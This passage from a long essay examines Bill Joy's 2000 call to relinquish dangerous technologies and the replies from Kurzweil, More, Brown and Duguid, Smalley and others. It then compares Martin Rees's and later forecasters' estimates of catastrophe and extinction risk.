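But the calculation counts any attack that gets past the defence as a catastrophe, and an attack with an infectious disease need not become one. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. The outbreak will shrink if people prevent more than two-thirds of those infections, because each case will then lead to less than one new case on average. Vaccines, masks and quick tests can all contribute, and none of them has to be perfect. A defence against a nuclear missile does have to be nearly perfect, because the missile does all its damage at once. Joy applied the same standard to replicators, although they take time to spread, which gives defenders some time to respond.

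His claim about side effects is also too general. It is reasonable for Drexler's machines, which would be active throughout the environment and difficult to test, but air filters and stockpiles of medicine could not damage the biosphere in that way. His comparison with the immune system also supports building defenses to some extent, because animals are much better off with an immune system than without one, despite the diseases it occasionally causes.

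Joy gave a better argument six years later. He told Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, that the tools for curing AIDS or influenza could also help someone with bad intentions if scientists made them available to everyone. The research behind a drug may teach people how to make a worse disease, even if the drug itself is harmless. This is a good reason to be careful about how scientists do defensive research and who can see the results. It does not show that people would be safer without that research, especially since natural diseases will keep arriving regardless.

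### The programme

After ruling out escape and shields, Joy proposed to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He accepted that people had valued the search for knowledge since ancient times, but thought they should reconsider even this if unlimited research put humanity in danger of extinction.

Joy's main evidence that relinquishment was possible was the American decision to give up biological weapons. In his account, the United States realised that these weapons took enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them. He cited a 1999 talk by Matthew Meselson, who had pressed a similar argument on the government. But the officials who advised Nixon put more weight on the weapons' lack of military usefulness, which makes the decision a much weaker precedent for giving up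 technologies that companies and patients badly want.

Joy hoped that countries could make a habit of relinquishment, and he thought they might give up nuclear weapons next. He admitted that this would be hard, since the US Senate had just rejected a treaty to ban nuclear tests. But he thought that reducing the worldwide total to a hundred weapons would be considerably easier than abolishing them all, and would be enough to remove the danger of extinction.

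Someone would also have to check that laboratories and companies had stopped. Joy proposed inspections like those for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as buildings. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, but diplomats were still negotiating to add them when Joy was writing, so he had some reason to expect a working model. Still, he was proposing a larger version of a system that governments had not managed to set up for weapons that nobody was allowed to sell.

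Joy recognized that inspectors would need to look inside companies that depend on trade secrets, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom. He suggested new legal protection for intellectual property, so that companies could allow inspections without losing their inventions, but did not say how it would work. Patents already offer protection of this kind by giving inventors a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the details, but publishing the details of a dangerous method would be unsafe.

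Joy wanted scientists and engineers to help with enforcement by adopting a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and reporting violations, "even at high personal cost". Hans Bethe had already asked all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. Insiders can often see what inspectors would miss, so this part of the programme could be useful even without a treaty. But an oath binds only those who take it, and scientists can keep it while doing research whose dangers nobody has yet recognised. The business venture Joy feared most would probably employ such scientists.

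The last part of Joy's programme was a change in what people want. He had been reading the French writer Jacques Attali, who distinguished utopias of eternity, liberty, equality and fraternity, and the Dalai Lama, who argued that neither material progress nor the power of knowledge is the key to happiness. Joy thought Kurzweil's dream of near immortality was a poor choice of utopia, and that people should find outlets for their creativity other than endless economic growth. This addresses a gap in his case, because if customers did not much want GNR, companies would have less reason to develop it and governments could give it up more easily. But many of those customers would be sick people hoping for a cure, and they are unlikely to give up that hope for the sake of an ideal such as fraternity.

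### Which research should stop?

Joy never said which research should stop. He clearly did not mean all of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), because he thought golden rice, which was engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably good if its developers took proper care. He wrote that people might understand what to relinquish if they could first agree on what they wanted and where they were heading. Deciding what to forbid therefore depends on people agreeing about the purpose of human life, which they have never done.

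In his defence, Joy presented the essay as the start of a discussion. He asked the American Academy to extend its work with the Pugwash conferences to the subject, and complained that those meetings had begun about fifteen years too late to prevent the nuclear arms race. He was also right not to draw up a list of forbidden experiments by himself, since he knew more about computers than about viruses. The biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA could name the experiments because they had planned to do them. But until somebody defines which work is forbidden and which is legitimate, nobody can say whether inspections would be possible, even at great expense.

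Joy did give a specific example in 2005. Scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed 50 million people in 1918, and the US government had put its full genome in a public database. In a *New York Times* article, *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) objected that the genome was in effect the design of a weapon. Building an atomic bomb from a design still requires plutonium or enriched uranium, but making the virus from its genome would require no rare material. Kurzweil and Joy thought making the virus from scratch would be difficult but possible, and adding its genes to an ordinary flu virus would be easier. They proposed that scientists publish particular findings, such as a mutation that helps explain why the virus was so deadly, and share the full sequence only with colleagues who gave assurances about security.

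This proposal is much more practical than the one in *Wired*. It resembles the committee through which American physicists controlled papers on fission in 1940, and it concerns publication more than research. Such restraint can fail quickly, as it did here, because the sequence was already public. Kurzweil and Joy compared their request to rounding up horses that had already left the barn. The proposal also would not have prevented the virus from existing again, since the scientists would still have rebuilt it.

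The same article called for a large government programme to develop defences against new viruses. Five years earlier Joy had argued that shields against genetic engineering would come too late and do as much harm as the threat. He had been changing his mind for some time. In Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), he said he had written two book manuscripts since the essay. The first was a warning, which he thought people no longer needed. The second was about what to do, and he was holding it back because his own prescriptions did not satisfy him. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* reported that by then he was saying people should "give the good guys a head start", which is close to Bostrom's principle of speeding up protective technologies. In 2006 his venture capital firm raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparedness, including new antiviral drugs, faster diagnosis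 and vaccines that are quick to produce.

Joy still wanted limits in 2006, when he said in his talk *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about* that society had to restrict individuals' access to "pandemic power". He said it also needed sensible defences, because no restriction would stop every crazy person. In a passage from the talk quoted in Peterson's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*, he added that more technology could not solve the problem of managing technology, and that people needed better policy. These positions are compatible, because a restriction that stops most attackers is worth having if defences can deal with the rest, and those defences may succeed against three attackers even if they would fail against a thousand. Joy's 2000 essay would have been stronger if it had combined restrictions with defences.

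His new policy was to make companies insure against the catastrophes they might cause. He explained to Huang that if companies had to pay in advance, dangerous products would become expensive and the most dangerous would disappear from the market. This would at least give companies a reason to hold back, which the original programme lacked. But in a note to his own essay, Joy had cited a serious problem with such schemes, raised by David Forrest, a writer on nanotechnology: no developer could bear the cost of destroying the biosphere. An insurer could not bear it either. If a product had a one in a thousand chance each year of doing $10 trillion of damage, a fair premium would be $10 billion a year. But an insurer with only $10 billion would go bankrupt after paying that much, so it would expect to pay out just $10 million a year on average and could profitably charge far too little. Insurance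 may work for accidents that leave someone able to pay, but most of the disasters in Joy's essay were larger than that.

### His forecasts in 2026

Joy predicted that by 2030 people would be able to build, in quantity, computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. The figure comes from supposing that power doubles every eighteen months. Thirty years then contain 20 doublings, which gives

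2²⁰ = 1,048,576

Joy was too optimistic about ordinary computing but had the scale about right. The fastest personal computers of early 2000 could do at most about four billion simple calculations a second. A top graphics card for home computers in 2025 could do about a hundred trillion, or about 25,000 times as many. At Joy's rate the improvement by then should have been about 100,000-fold, so by this measure progress was roughly three years behind. If the card does the very rough calculations that are good enough for many AI programs, it can do several hundred thousand times as many as the older machines, although this is not a like-for-like comparison.

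Joy was wrong about how computers would become more powerful. Until 1999 he had expected progress in chips to run into physical limits around 2010. Then Brosl Hasslacher, a physicist he trusted, told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules replace transistors, was now practical. Joy expected it to become enormously profitable within the decade, but it did not. Manufacturers still make chips by printing transistors on silicon, and they gained much of the extra power by running many simple processors at once.

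The mistake matters more for his forecast about nanotechnology. Physicists had earlier persuaded him that it might never work, but Hasslacher's news changed his mind. He then judged a breakthrough to Drexler's assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years". That period ended in 2020, and nobody has built one. Pethokoukis, in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, writes that Joy's nanomachines are still a science-fiction cliché. The nanotechnology that companies sell is mostly better materials, such as waterproof fabrics and scratch-resistant coatings.

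Pethokoukis, who regards the essay as harmfully pessimistic, suggests that the fears Joy raised may partly explain why the US government never pursued Drexler's assemblers, although it began a National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. If so, this would be a striking case of relinquishment, but he offers no evidence of what officials were thinking. They may not have funded assemblers because they doubted the machines would work.

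Joy's third forecast was that growing computing power would make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that it would then be a small step to a robot that could make improved copies of itself. In about 2024 Pethokoukis thought that AI had only recently become powerful enough to deserve a serious debate about its effects on society. By 2026 AI programs could do skilled work in programming and mathematics, so the first half of the forecast looks much better than it did for most of the years since Joy made it. The second half looks worse, because no robot can build another from raw materials and the step from intelligence to self-copying hardware has turned out to be large.

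Software is different because anyone who has a program can copy it at once. The most capable AI programs, however, were developed in enormous data centres that only a few companies could afford, although Joy had written that the new technologies would not need large facilities. Inspectors could therefore notice the development of such a program more easily than he feared. Running a finished copy takes far less equipment, and his worry about freely copied knowledge still applies there.

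## Replies to Joy, 2000–2006

Reporters noticed Joy's essay mainly because of who had written it. Garreau (2000), in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, found the forecast striking because Joy had invented much of the technology in question. Markoff (2000) asked others in the industry for their views. Nathan Myhrvold, a physicist on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, answered that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, because change frightens them. This is a fair reason to distrust such predictions, but it does not address Joy's point that earlier weapons could not copy themselves. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* called the essay a landmark but considered the proposed inspections impractical and doubted that a robotic world would arrive in our lifetime.

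Joy was less sure of his remedy than the essay suggests. He told Markoff he doubted that anyone could rein in commercial development. He also said that humanity could survive, "but not without additional care". Others soon wrote longer replies, and they disagreed with one another almost as much as with Joy.

### Kurzweil's finer line

Kurzweil's ideas had frightened Joy into writing the essay, and Kurzweil did not retract them. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the dangers impossible. He expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory could soon make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He thought self-copying nanomachines were at least one decade away and probably more than two. But he rejected Joy's proposal to give up the dangerous technologies.

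Kurzweil argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as a single project, because engineers in many industries are making things smaller for different reasons and will reach the scale of molecules if they all carry on. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he said that giving up nanotechnology would mean giving up essentially all technology. He also thought that any company or country that held back would ruin itself. In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004), he added that stopping GNR (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics) would require "a totalitarian system", and repeated an earlier warning that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists.

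Kurzweil's warning about hidden groups is hard to reconcile with his view that nanotechnology grows out of hundreds of ordinary commercial projects. If those projects stopped, a hidden group would make slow progress without customers, suppliers or journals. Biopreparat worked in secret on a large scale, but a superpower was paying for it. The warning is more persuasive where open work has already produced the dangerous methods, because a small group then only has to use them.

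Kurzweil's alternative was "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular dangerous applications while the wider field goes on. One example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that nanotechnologists should not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. Another was Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a machine has to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central computer each time, instead of carrying them. If the machines began to multiply dangerously, the operators could stop sending instructions. Living cells carry their own instructions, so Kurzweil thought nanotechnology could be made safer than biotechnology in this respect.

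Such designs guard against accidents but do little against deliberate misuse, and Kurzweil conceded that each level of protection works only up to a certain level of sophistication. A narrow ban is also harder to check than a broad one. An inspector might establish whether a laboratory does nanotechnology, but would struggle to judge whether one of its devices could survive outdoors. In 1946 the State Department's consultants had proposed taking whole mines and plants out of national hands for this reason. Kurzweil also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, so his programme was intrusive too, though less so than Joy's.

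Joy and Kurzweil may not have disagreed much. Kurzweil wrote that any disagreement was about the "granularity" of relinquishment, or how much of each field to give up, and Joy had never said how much he wanted to stop.

### Are computer viruses a good model?

Kurzweil's main evidence that defences can keep up was the history of computer viruses. When viruses first appeared, people feared that more sophisticated ones would destroy the networks they spread through, but programmers developed defences. Kurzweil estimated the damage at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people get from computers. In 2004 he attributed this success to responsible programmers being free to learn how viruses work. IEET's *Open the Future* argues that keeping most people ignorant of software does not stop viruses and only gives a knowledgeable few more power over everyone else, and it extends this argument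 to other dangerous technologies.

Kurzweil answered the objection that computer viruses do not kill people. He said that more people are willing to release viruses, and defenders take them less seriously, because they are fairly harmless. He argued that a lethal replicator would have fewer makers and provoke a much stronger response.

Both points are reasonable, but the comparison breaks down over repair. Programmers learned to stop computer viruses by suffering thousands of them. The owner of an infected machine can disconnect it, wipe it and restore the files from a copy, and the maker of the software can send a correction to everybody within days. For damage of this kind the average loss is a sensible measure. It is a poor one for damage that nobody can undo. Losing 0.1 per cent of the benefits of a technology every year is trivial, whereas a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction every year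 comes, over a century, to

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

Covid-19 was later a better test of Kurzweil's argument than software. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, vaccine designers in other countries began work within days, and by December doctors in Britain and the United States were giving the first injections. As Kurzweil had predicted, free access to knowledge and an intense response produced a defense, in this case a vaccine developed faster than any before it. But by then the disease had killed well over a million people, and it was much less deadly than smallpox. Kurzweil's argument holds for outbreaks that leave defenders a year to work in, but Joy was worried about faster ones.

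### More on the cost of waiting

The philosopher Max More thought relinquishment both unworkable and "ethically appalling". He had co-founded the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to overcome human limits. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he pointed out that billions of people were ill, injured or hungry, and that the technologies Joy wanted to limit might help them. Implants were already restoring sight and hearing to some people. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that people accept only because they are used to it.

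More's objection is much stronger against giving up a technology permanently than against a moratorium. Suppose, roughly, that the technologies would prevent 30 million deaths a year, more than half of all deaths in the world in 2000. Extinction at that time would have killed about six billion people, 200 times as many. A one-year delay would then save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point, even without counting future generations. A permanent ban is harder to defend because it would allow another 30 million deaths every year, and after two centuries the total would equal the deaths from the extinction it was meant to prevent.

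He would have rejected this calculation, because he thought relinquishment would not make anyone safer. He put its chance of succeeding worldwide at practically zero, and he believed that partial relinquishment would make disaster more likely by disarming responsible people. The moral case therefore depends mostly on the practical one. At one point, though, he wrote that relinquishment might not be the right choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival. A person can reasonably take that risk with his own life, but Jonas's objection that nobody may gamble with everyone else's seems right here.

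More also asked what enforcement would involve. Past attempts to limit knowledge had meant burning books, forbidding people to read dangerous ideas and putting science under state control, and he thought coercion would turn Joy's plan from a fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". Nixon's decision and the recombinant DNA pause needed no such coercion, but in both cases the people giving something up had agreed to it. Joy wanted inspections of laboratories and companies worldwide, many of them unwilling, and he never explained who would control the inspectors.

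More's ranking of the dangers has not held up well. He skipped genetic engineering because he thought it insignificant compared with nanotechnology and runaway artificial intelligence. Within five years, scientists had rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, while nobody has yet built a molecular assembler.

### The institutions missing from the forecast

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, argued that Joy, like hopeful and gloomy forecasters in general, wrongly assumed that a technology would do whatever it could do. They called this tunnel vision because it leaves out governments, courts, markets and protest movements. They teased futurologists for counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy.

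Nuclear power was Brown and Duguid's main example in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would heat people's houses and that a reactor the size of a typewriter would drive a car. As late as 1974, they write, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Technical difficulties, cost, regulation, local opposition and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had slowed the industry.

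Genetically modified food had met similar resistance within a few years. Protesters attacked seed companies in India, European governments put up legal barriers, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis earned less than a million dollars from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when traces of it turned up in other crops.

These examples weaken Kurzweil's argument more than Joy's. Kurzweil held that only a dictatorship could stop a profitable technology, yet consumers, farmers and democratic governments had held back two of them. He complained to Congress about the opposition to modified crops, which strongly suggests that it had some effect. If Brown and Duguid are right about the power of institutions, relinquishment is more feasible than its critics supposed.

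But the restraints they describe work best on products that need customers and sites that neighbours can see. Public opposition held back nuclear power stations but did not prevent the United States and the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands of warheads. Much of the resistance to nuclear power also came after serious accidents, and Joy feared that the first accident with a replicator might leave no chance to reconsider.

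Brown and Duguid tried to answer this by arguing that nothing copies itself in isolation. A replicator needs food, suitable conditions and freedom from enemies, and the first artificial ones would be feeble and survive only in carefully controlled surroundings. People could therefore limit them by controlling those surroundings, as they had limited disease by improving sanitation and tracing infections. This is convincing for machines but less so for germs, whose surroundings include us. Brown and Duguid replied that a virus that is too efficient kills its hosts and so can no longer spread. That describes which viruses tend to survive over many generations, but it is little protection against a single outbreak, especially if people can pass on the infection before they feel ill.

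Brown and Duguid were also confident that robots could not learn in any significant way and would long lack common sense. They cited a conference in 2000 at which specialists rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five. This part of their reply now looks complacent, because computer programs have since learned to converse fluently and to do much else on the pair's list of human accomplishments. Brown and Duguid had warned others against extrapolating from current technology, but they did so themselves when they assumed that the limits of robots at the time would last.

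Their best point was that a warning like Joy's can itself do both good and harm. They noted that Thomas Malthus, who predicted in the eighteenth century that population would outgrow the food supply, had helped to prevent that outcome by warning of it. But his exaggeration also gave Britain a rationale for harsh laws on poor relief. They feared that overstating the new dangers might likewise persuade people to treat civil liberties as a luxury. Jonas had noticed only that a warning can help prevent a disaster. The harm that exaggeration can do gives those who warn of disaster a reason to get the probabilities right.

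### Could anyone build an assembler?

Some critics denied that there was much to fear. According to the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that faster chips need not become smarter, let alone copy themselves. He added that people still cannot agree on whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly judge inventions that do not exist yet. But if people cannot foresee the consequences of an invention, they also cannot promise that it is safe.

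The most serious dispute of this kind concerned Drexler's assembler. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, attacked the idea in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He argued that a machine building something atom by atom would have to control every atom near the reaction, which would require many tiny "fingers". The fingers would be made of atoms too, so there would be no room for them all, which he called the "fat fingers" problem. They would also tend to bond with the atoms they were holding and would be unable to release them, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem.

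Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, as enzymes and ribosomes do in living cells. In their exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that enzymes work in water and that nobody can make steel or silicon crystals that way. Drexler answered that his machines would use mechanical positioning and would need neither water nor enzymes. Smalley said this left out the chemistry, and accused Drexler and his followers of frightening children with stories about self-copying robots.

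Neither Smalley nor Drexler settled whether molecular assemblers are possible. Smalley first argued against a design that Drexler did not advocate, and ribosomes show that molecular machines can build things by following a programme. But Drexler claimed that assemblers could make a far wider range of products than any ribosome does, and he supported this with calculations and computer simulations, not a working device. More than twenty years later, nobody has built one, which favours Smalley on the practical question but does not prove that assemblers are impossible. Smalley's argument also does not address Joy's fears about genetics, because replicators that work in water have existed for billions of years.

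The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for an independent opinion on nanotechnology, and their report appeared in July 2004. The academies found no evidence that anyone would make self-copying nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about very small manufactured particles, which might be toxic in ways that larger pieces of the same material are not. They recommended that regulators treat such particles as new substances, and that nobody release them to clean up polluted land or water until research had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. They were proposing a moratorium on one application, with a stated condition for ending it, which is close to what Kurzweil meant by a fine line.

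By then Drexler himself no longer thought that useful nanotechnology required free-moving replicators. They had once seemed necessary because a single assembler would be far too slow. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so a machine that placed a billion atoms a second would need some 19 million years to assemble them. Self-copying was one way to get enough machines. In their 2004 paper, Drexler and Chris Phoenix described another, a desktop factory with many small devices fixed in place, which would need outside supplies of power, materials and instructions. Such a factory could be instructed to make the parts for a second factory, but nothing in it could escape and sustain itself on materials from the environment. They thought that someone could still build a dangerous replicator on purpose, and that governments had more reason to worry about an arms race in new weapons.

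There is much less reason to fear an accident with nanotechnology if manufacturers build machines that have to be fed their materials. They have a commercial reason to do so, because these machines are simpler than ones that forage for their own. The design does not protect against someone who knows the methods and wants to do harm.

### Allies with other reasons

The environmentalist Bill McKibben reached a conclusion like Joy's by a different route in his book *Enough* (2003). He accepted gene therapy for sick patients but opposed altering the genes that parents pass on to their children. He argued that a child whose parents had bought her a talent could never be sure that her achievements were her own. Kurzweil quotes McKibben's comparison of technology to beer, where one beer is good and two may be better, but eight are almost certainly a mistake. Kurzweil objected that this ignores the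 suffering that further progress could relieve.

McKibben worried mainly that people would lose the sense that their lives had meaning, whereas Joy worried mainly that they would die. If engineers proved that a technique was perfectly safe, Joy would lose his main reason for giving it up, but McKibben would worry more, because more parents would use it. McKibben's position is closer than Joy's to Jonas's demand for a "genuine" human life. It is also harder to turn into policy, because people can't settle disagreements about what makes a life meaningful with a safety test.

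In January 2003 the ETC Group, a small campaigning organisation based in Canada, called on governments to halt the commercial production of new nanomaterials while they assessed the effects on health, the environment and society. It discussed runaway replicators but gave more attention to untested particles in products already on sale, and to the power that a few large companies would gain by patenting basic materials. The concern about corporate power would have remained even if nanotechnology had been entirely safe.

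American legislators were not receptive. At the hearing in April 2003, Representative Nick Smith attacked unnamed groups that called nanotechnology "the next asbestos" and wanted a complete moratorium on it. He accused them of blurring real risks with science fiction. The committee's briefing, printed in the House Committee on Science record, noted that many experts considered Joy's predictions science fiction too, although it credited him with starting a debate. Congress passed a nanotechnology act that year which authorised about $3.7 billion for research over four years and required some study of the technology's social effects. Joy's warning helped to produce a modest budget for ethics in nanotechnology, but not the inspections and oath he had hoped for.

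### What Joy did next

Joy left Sun in 2003 and joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 2005. In October of that year he and Kurzweil published their objection to the release of the 1918 influenza genome, joining an existing debate about publishing research on pathogens. This was a bigger step for Kurzweil than for Joy, because twenty months earlier Kurzweil had said that restricting knowledge of computer viruses would have made the world less stable.

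*Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* accuses Kurzweil of inconsistency for a related reason. He wanted an open market to develop artificial intelligence and argued against secret government programmes, yet he preferred secrecy for a virus that the reviewer thought less dangerous. Kurzweil could reply that openness helps most when defenders can act on new information faster than attackers can, which is often true of software but was not true of influenza in 2005, when a new vaccine took many months to make. But he would then have to show whether it is true of artificial intelligence, and his general praise of openness does not do so.

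The influenza article and his firm's 2006 biodefence fund were to some extent a move from relinquishment to defence, because Joy was now helping to pay for the kind of shield he had dismissed in 2000. A venture fund is imperfect evidence of a person's beliefs, since its investors also hope to make money, but his 2006 talk also suggests that he had moved towards defence.

Joy still favored restraint, but by 2005 he wanted people to refrain from publishing certain results, rather than from pursuing certain kinds of knowledge as he had in 2000. He may have been readier for this change than his critics knew, since he had told a reporter shortly before the essay came out that he doubted anyone could restrain commerce. The new position also committed him to some of the research he had feared. Quick tests and fast vaccines depend on the same skill in reading and rewriting genes that someone would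 need to make a plague, so an investor in them has to want that skill to improve.

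## Martin Rees's even odds, 2003

Joy had taken his odds of human survival from Leslie and Kurzweil. In 2003 Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, published his own estimate in a book called *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States. Rees recalled in a talk printed by the New Statesman (2014) that he had put a question mark after the British title, but his publisher deleted it.

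### What the odds were about

Rees put the odds that "our present civilisation on Earth" would last out the century at "no better than fifty-fifty". Yetman (2026), in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, quotes the full sentence. In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision about the book, Rees said he meant a 50 per cent chance of a setback "as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war", and that he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. The bookseller QBD's description, *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, wrongly applies the 50/50 odds to the survival of "our species".

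Rees did not calculate the odds. He had collected notes from years of lectures on arms control, the environment and scientific responsibility, and he quoted specialists on subjects he did not know well. Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review for the *Independent*, called the odds "pretty much guesswork". Turney did not find this reassuring, since most of the dangers were very unlikely but would cause enormous losses.

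Biology alarmed Rees most. He feared both terrorism and accidents, and used "bioerror" for an accident that does as much harm as a terrorist attack. He told Vision that a small fraction of people had always wanted to cause mass destruction, but until then they could do only limited damage. New technology might let one of them cause a catastrophe, and an interconnected society would suffer more from it. He also thought the end of the Cold War had reduced the nuclear danger only temporarily, because a new standoff between great powers could develop within a hundred years and nobody could uninvent the weapons.

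Much of this was Joy's argument about small groups. But Rees's estimate also covered nuclear war and environmental disaster, so it does not measure how much safer people would be if they gave up any particular technology.

### Experiments that might destroy the Earth

Rees also worried about experiments in which physicists smash atomic nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Such a collision might conceivably produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. If strangelets were stable and attracted ordinary nuclei, one might turn everything it touched into strange matter until it had converted the whole Earth.

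Physicists had a good answer to this, which is that fast nuclei from space have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The comparison is imperfect, because a strangelet made in a collider might be almost at rest, while one made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before doing any harm. Physicists therefore also considered collisions between nuclei in open space, which could leave slow strangelets that would later fall into stars and destroy them. Colliders in New York State and near Geneva have since smashed heavy nuclei together for years without incident.

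If the chance of a disaster that killed everyone had been one in a billion, the expected deaths among the 6.3 billion or so people alive in 2003 would have been about six, which many governments would accept for a large construction project. That figure excludes everyone who might have lived later. In *Our final hour*, Rees (2003) suggested that the most crucial place and time since the big bang "could be here and now", because people alive today could destroy the immense future that humanity's descendants might have.

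According to Yetman, Rees thought that experiments with a "doomsday" risk should go ahead only with public approval. Approval would be hard to obtain, since nobody can speak for the whole world and voters would have to rely on physicists to estimate the risk. Still, it would be an improvement on 1945, when a few scientists decided in secret what risk of igniting the atmosphere everyone else should run. Public discussion would at least let outsiders check the calculations.

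### Restraint that nobody can enforce

Rees shared many of Joy's fears but had much less faith in relinquishment. He told Vision that scientists cannot predict how others will use a discovery, and that the same discovery can have good and bad uses, so avoiding all the risks would mean losing benefits people want. He hoped for pressure to steer technology towards environmentally harmless uses and to "underplay those technologies that are most threatening". He was no more specific than Joy about what this meant. He called miniaturisation benign because it lets people live better without using more raw materials, although tiny self-copying machines were among the dangers in his book.

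Rees favoured regulation but doubted that governments could enforce it worldwide. In 2002, he wrote that even if every country adopted effective rules, the chance of enforcing them was as small as with the drug laws. He repeated the comparison in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), a *New Statesman* article he wrote with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker.

The comparison with drug laws is too pessimistic in one respect, because drug dealers have millions of paying customers and someone making a plague has none. Drug laws also greatly reduced scientific research on the drugs, as Sandberg noted, so a ban on dangerous biology might still slow the discovery of new methods even if people evaded it as often. It would do much less to stop one determined person from using known methods, which is what Rees feared most.

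Rees was prepared to accept a good deal of surveillance. By Turney's account, the book's main suggestions were to narrow the gap between rich and poor and to prepare to tolerate surveillance of a kind that only police states had imposed before. Turney was disappointed to find so little else. Rees's own objection to bans also applies to surveillance, because an epidemic that starts in a country without it will still spread to countries that have it. Reducing the number of disaffected people, which Rees also recommended to Vision, would help and would not require inspectors, but it would be slow and could never reach everyone.

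### Comparing the estimates

A 50 per cent chance over the 97 years from 2003 to 2100 corresponds, if the risk is the same every year, to an annual risk of

1 − 0.5^(1/97) ≈ 0.71 per cent

In 2020 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that humanity would not get through the next hundred years at about one in six, according to the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020). That is equivalent to about 0.18 per cent a year. One in six is also the risk in Russian roulette, which Rees had called a "blazingly foolish" gamble in his book. Ord later raised his estimates for some dangers and lowered them for others, but kept the total at one in six, as the Oman Observer's *Will we survive the next 100 years?* reports.

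Rees's annual rate is about four times Ord's, but Rees included disasters that people could recover from, while Ord counted only existential catastrophes. Both estimates could be right if about one in three of the setbacks Rees feared turned out to be permanent.

The largest systematic attempt to produce such estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 people in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Some were specialists in particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. They made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The results, published in 2023, distinguish a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity within five years from extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

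The table converts the main estimates to annual rates. It includes an informal survey of experts at a 2008 Oxford conference and a statement, reported by Yetman, from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic.

| Source | Event | Estimate | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Extinction | 30% in 500 years | 0.07% |
| Rees, 2003 | Setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war | 50% by 2100 | 0.71% |
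| Oxford survey, 2008 | Extinction | 19% by 2100 | 0.23% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 6 in 100 years | 0.18% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | 20% by 2100 | 0.29% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | 9% by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction | 6% by 2100 | 0.08% |
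| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 1% by 2100 | 0.01% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Over 10% in ten years | Over 1% |

The tournament's "catastrophe" category is the closest match to what Rees had in mind, and both groups thought it much less likely than he did. After months of argument, their estimates still differed by a factor of two for catastrophe and six for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions that had been answered by mid-2025, so their track records do not establish which group is right. Skill at short-range questions also may not carry over to extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, points out that extinction would require events that have been very improbable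 or have never happened, which leaves forecasters little evidence to use.

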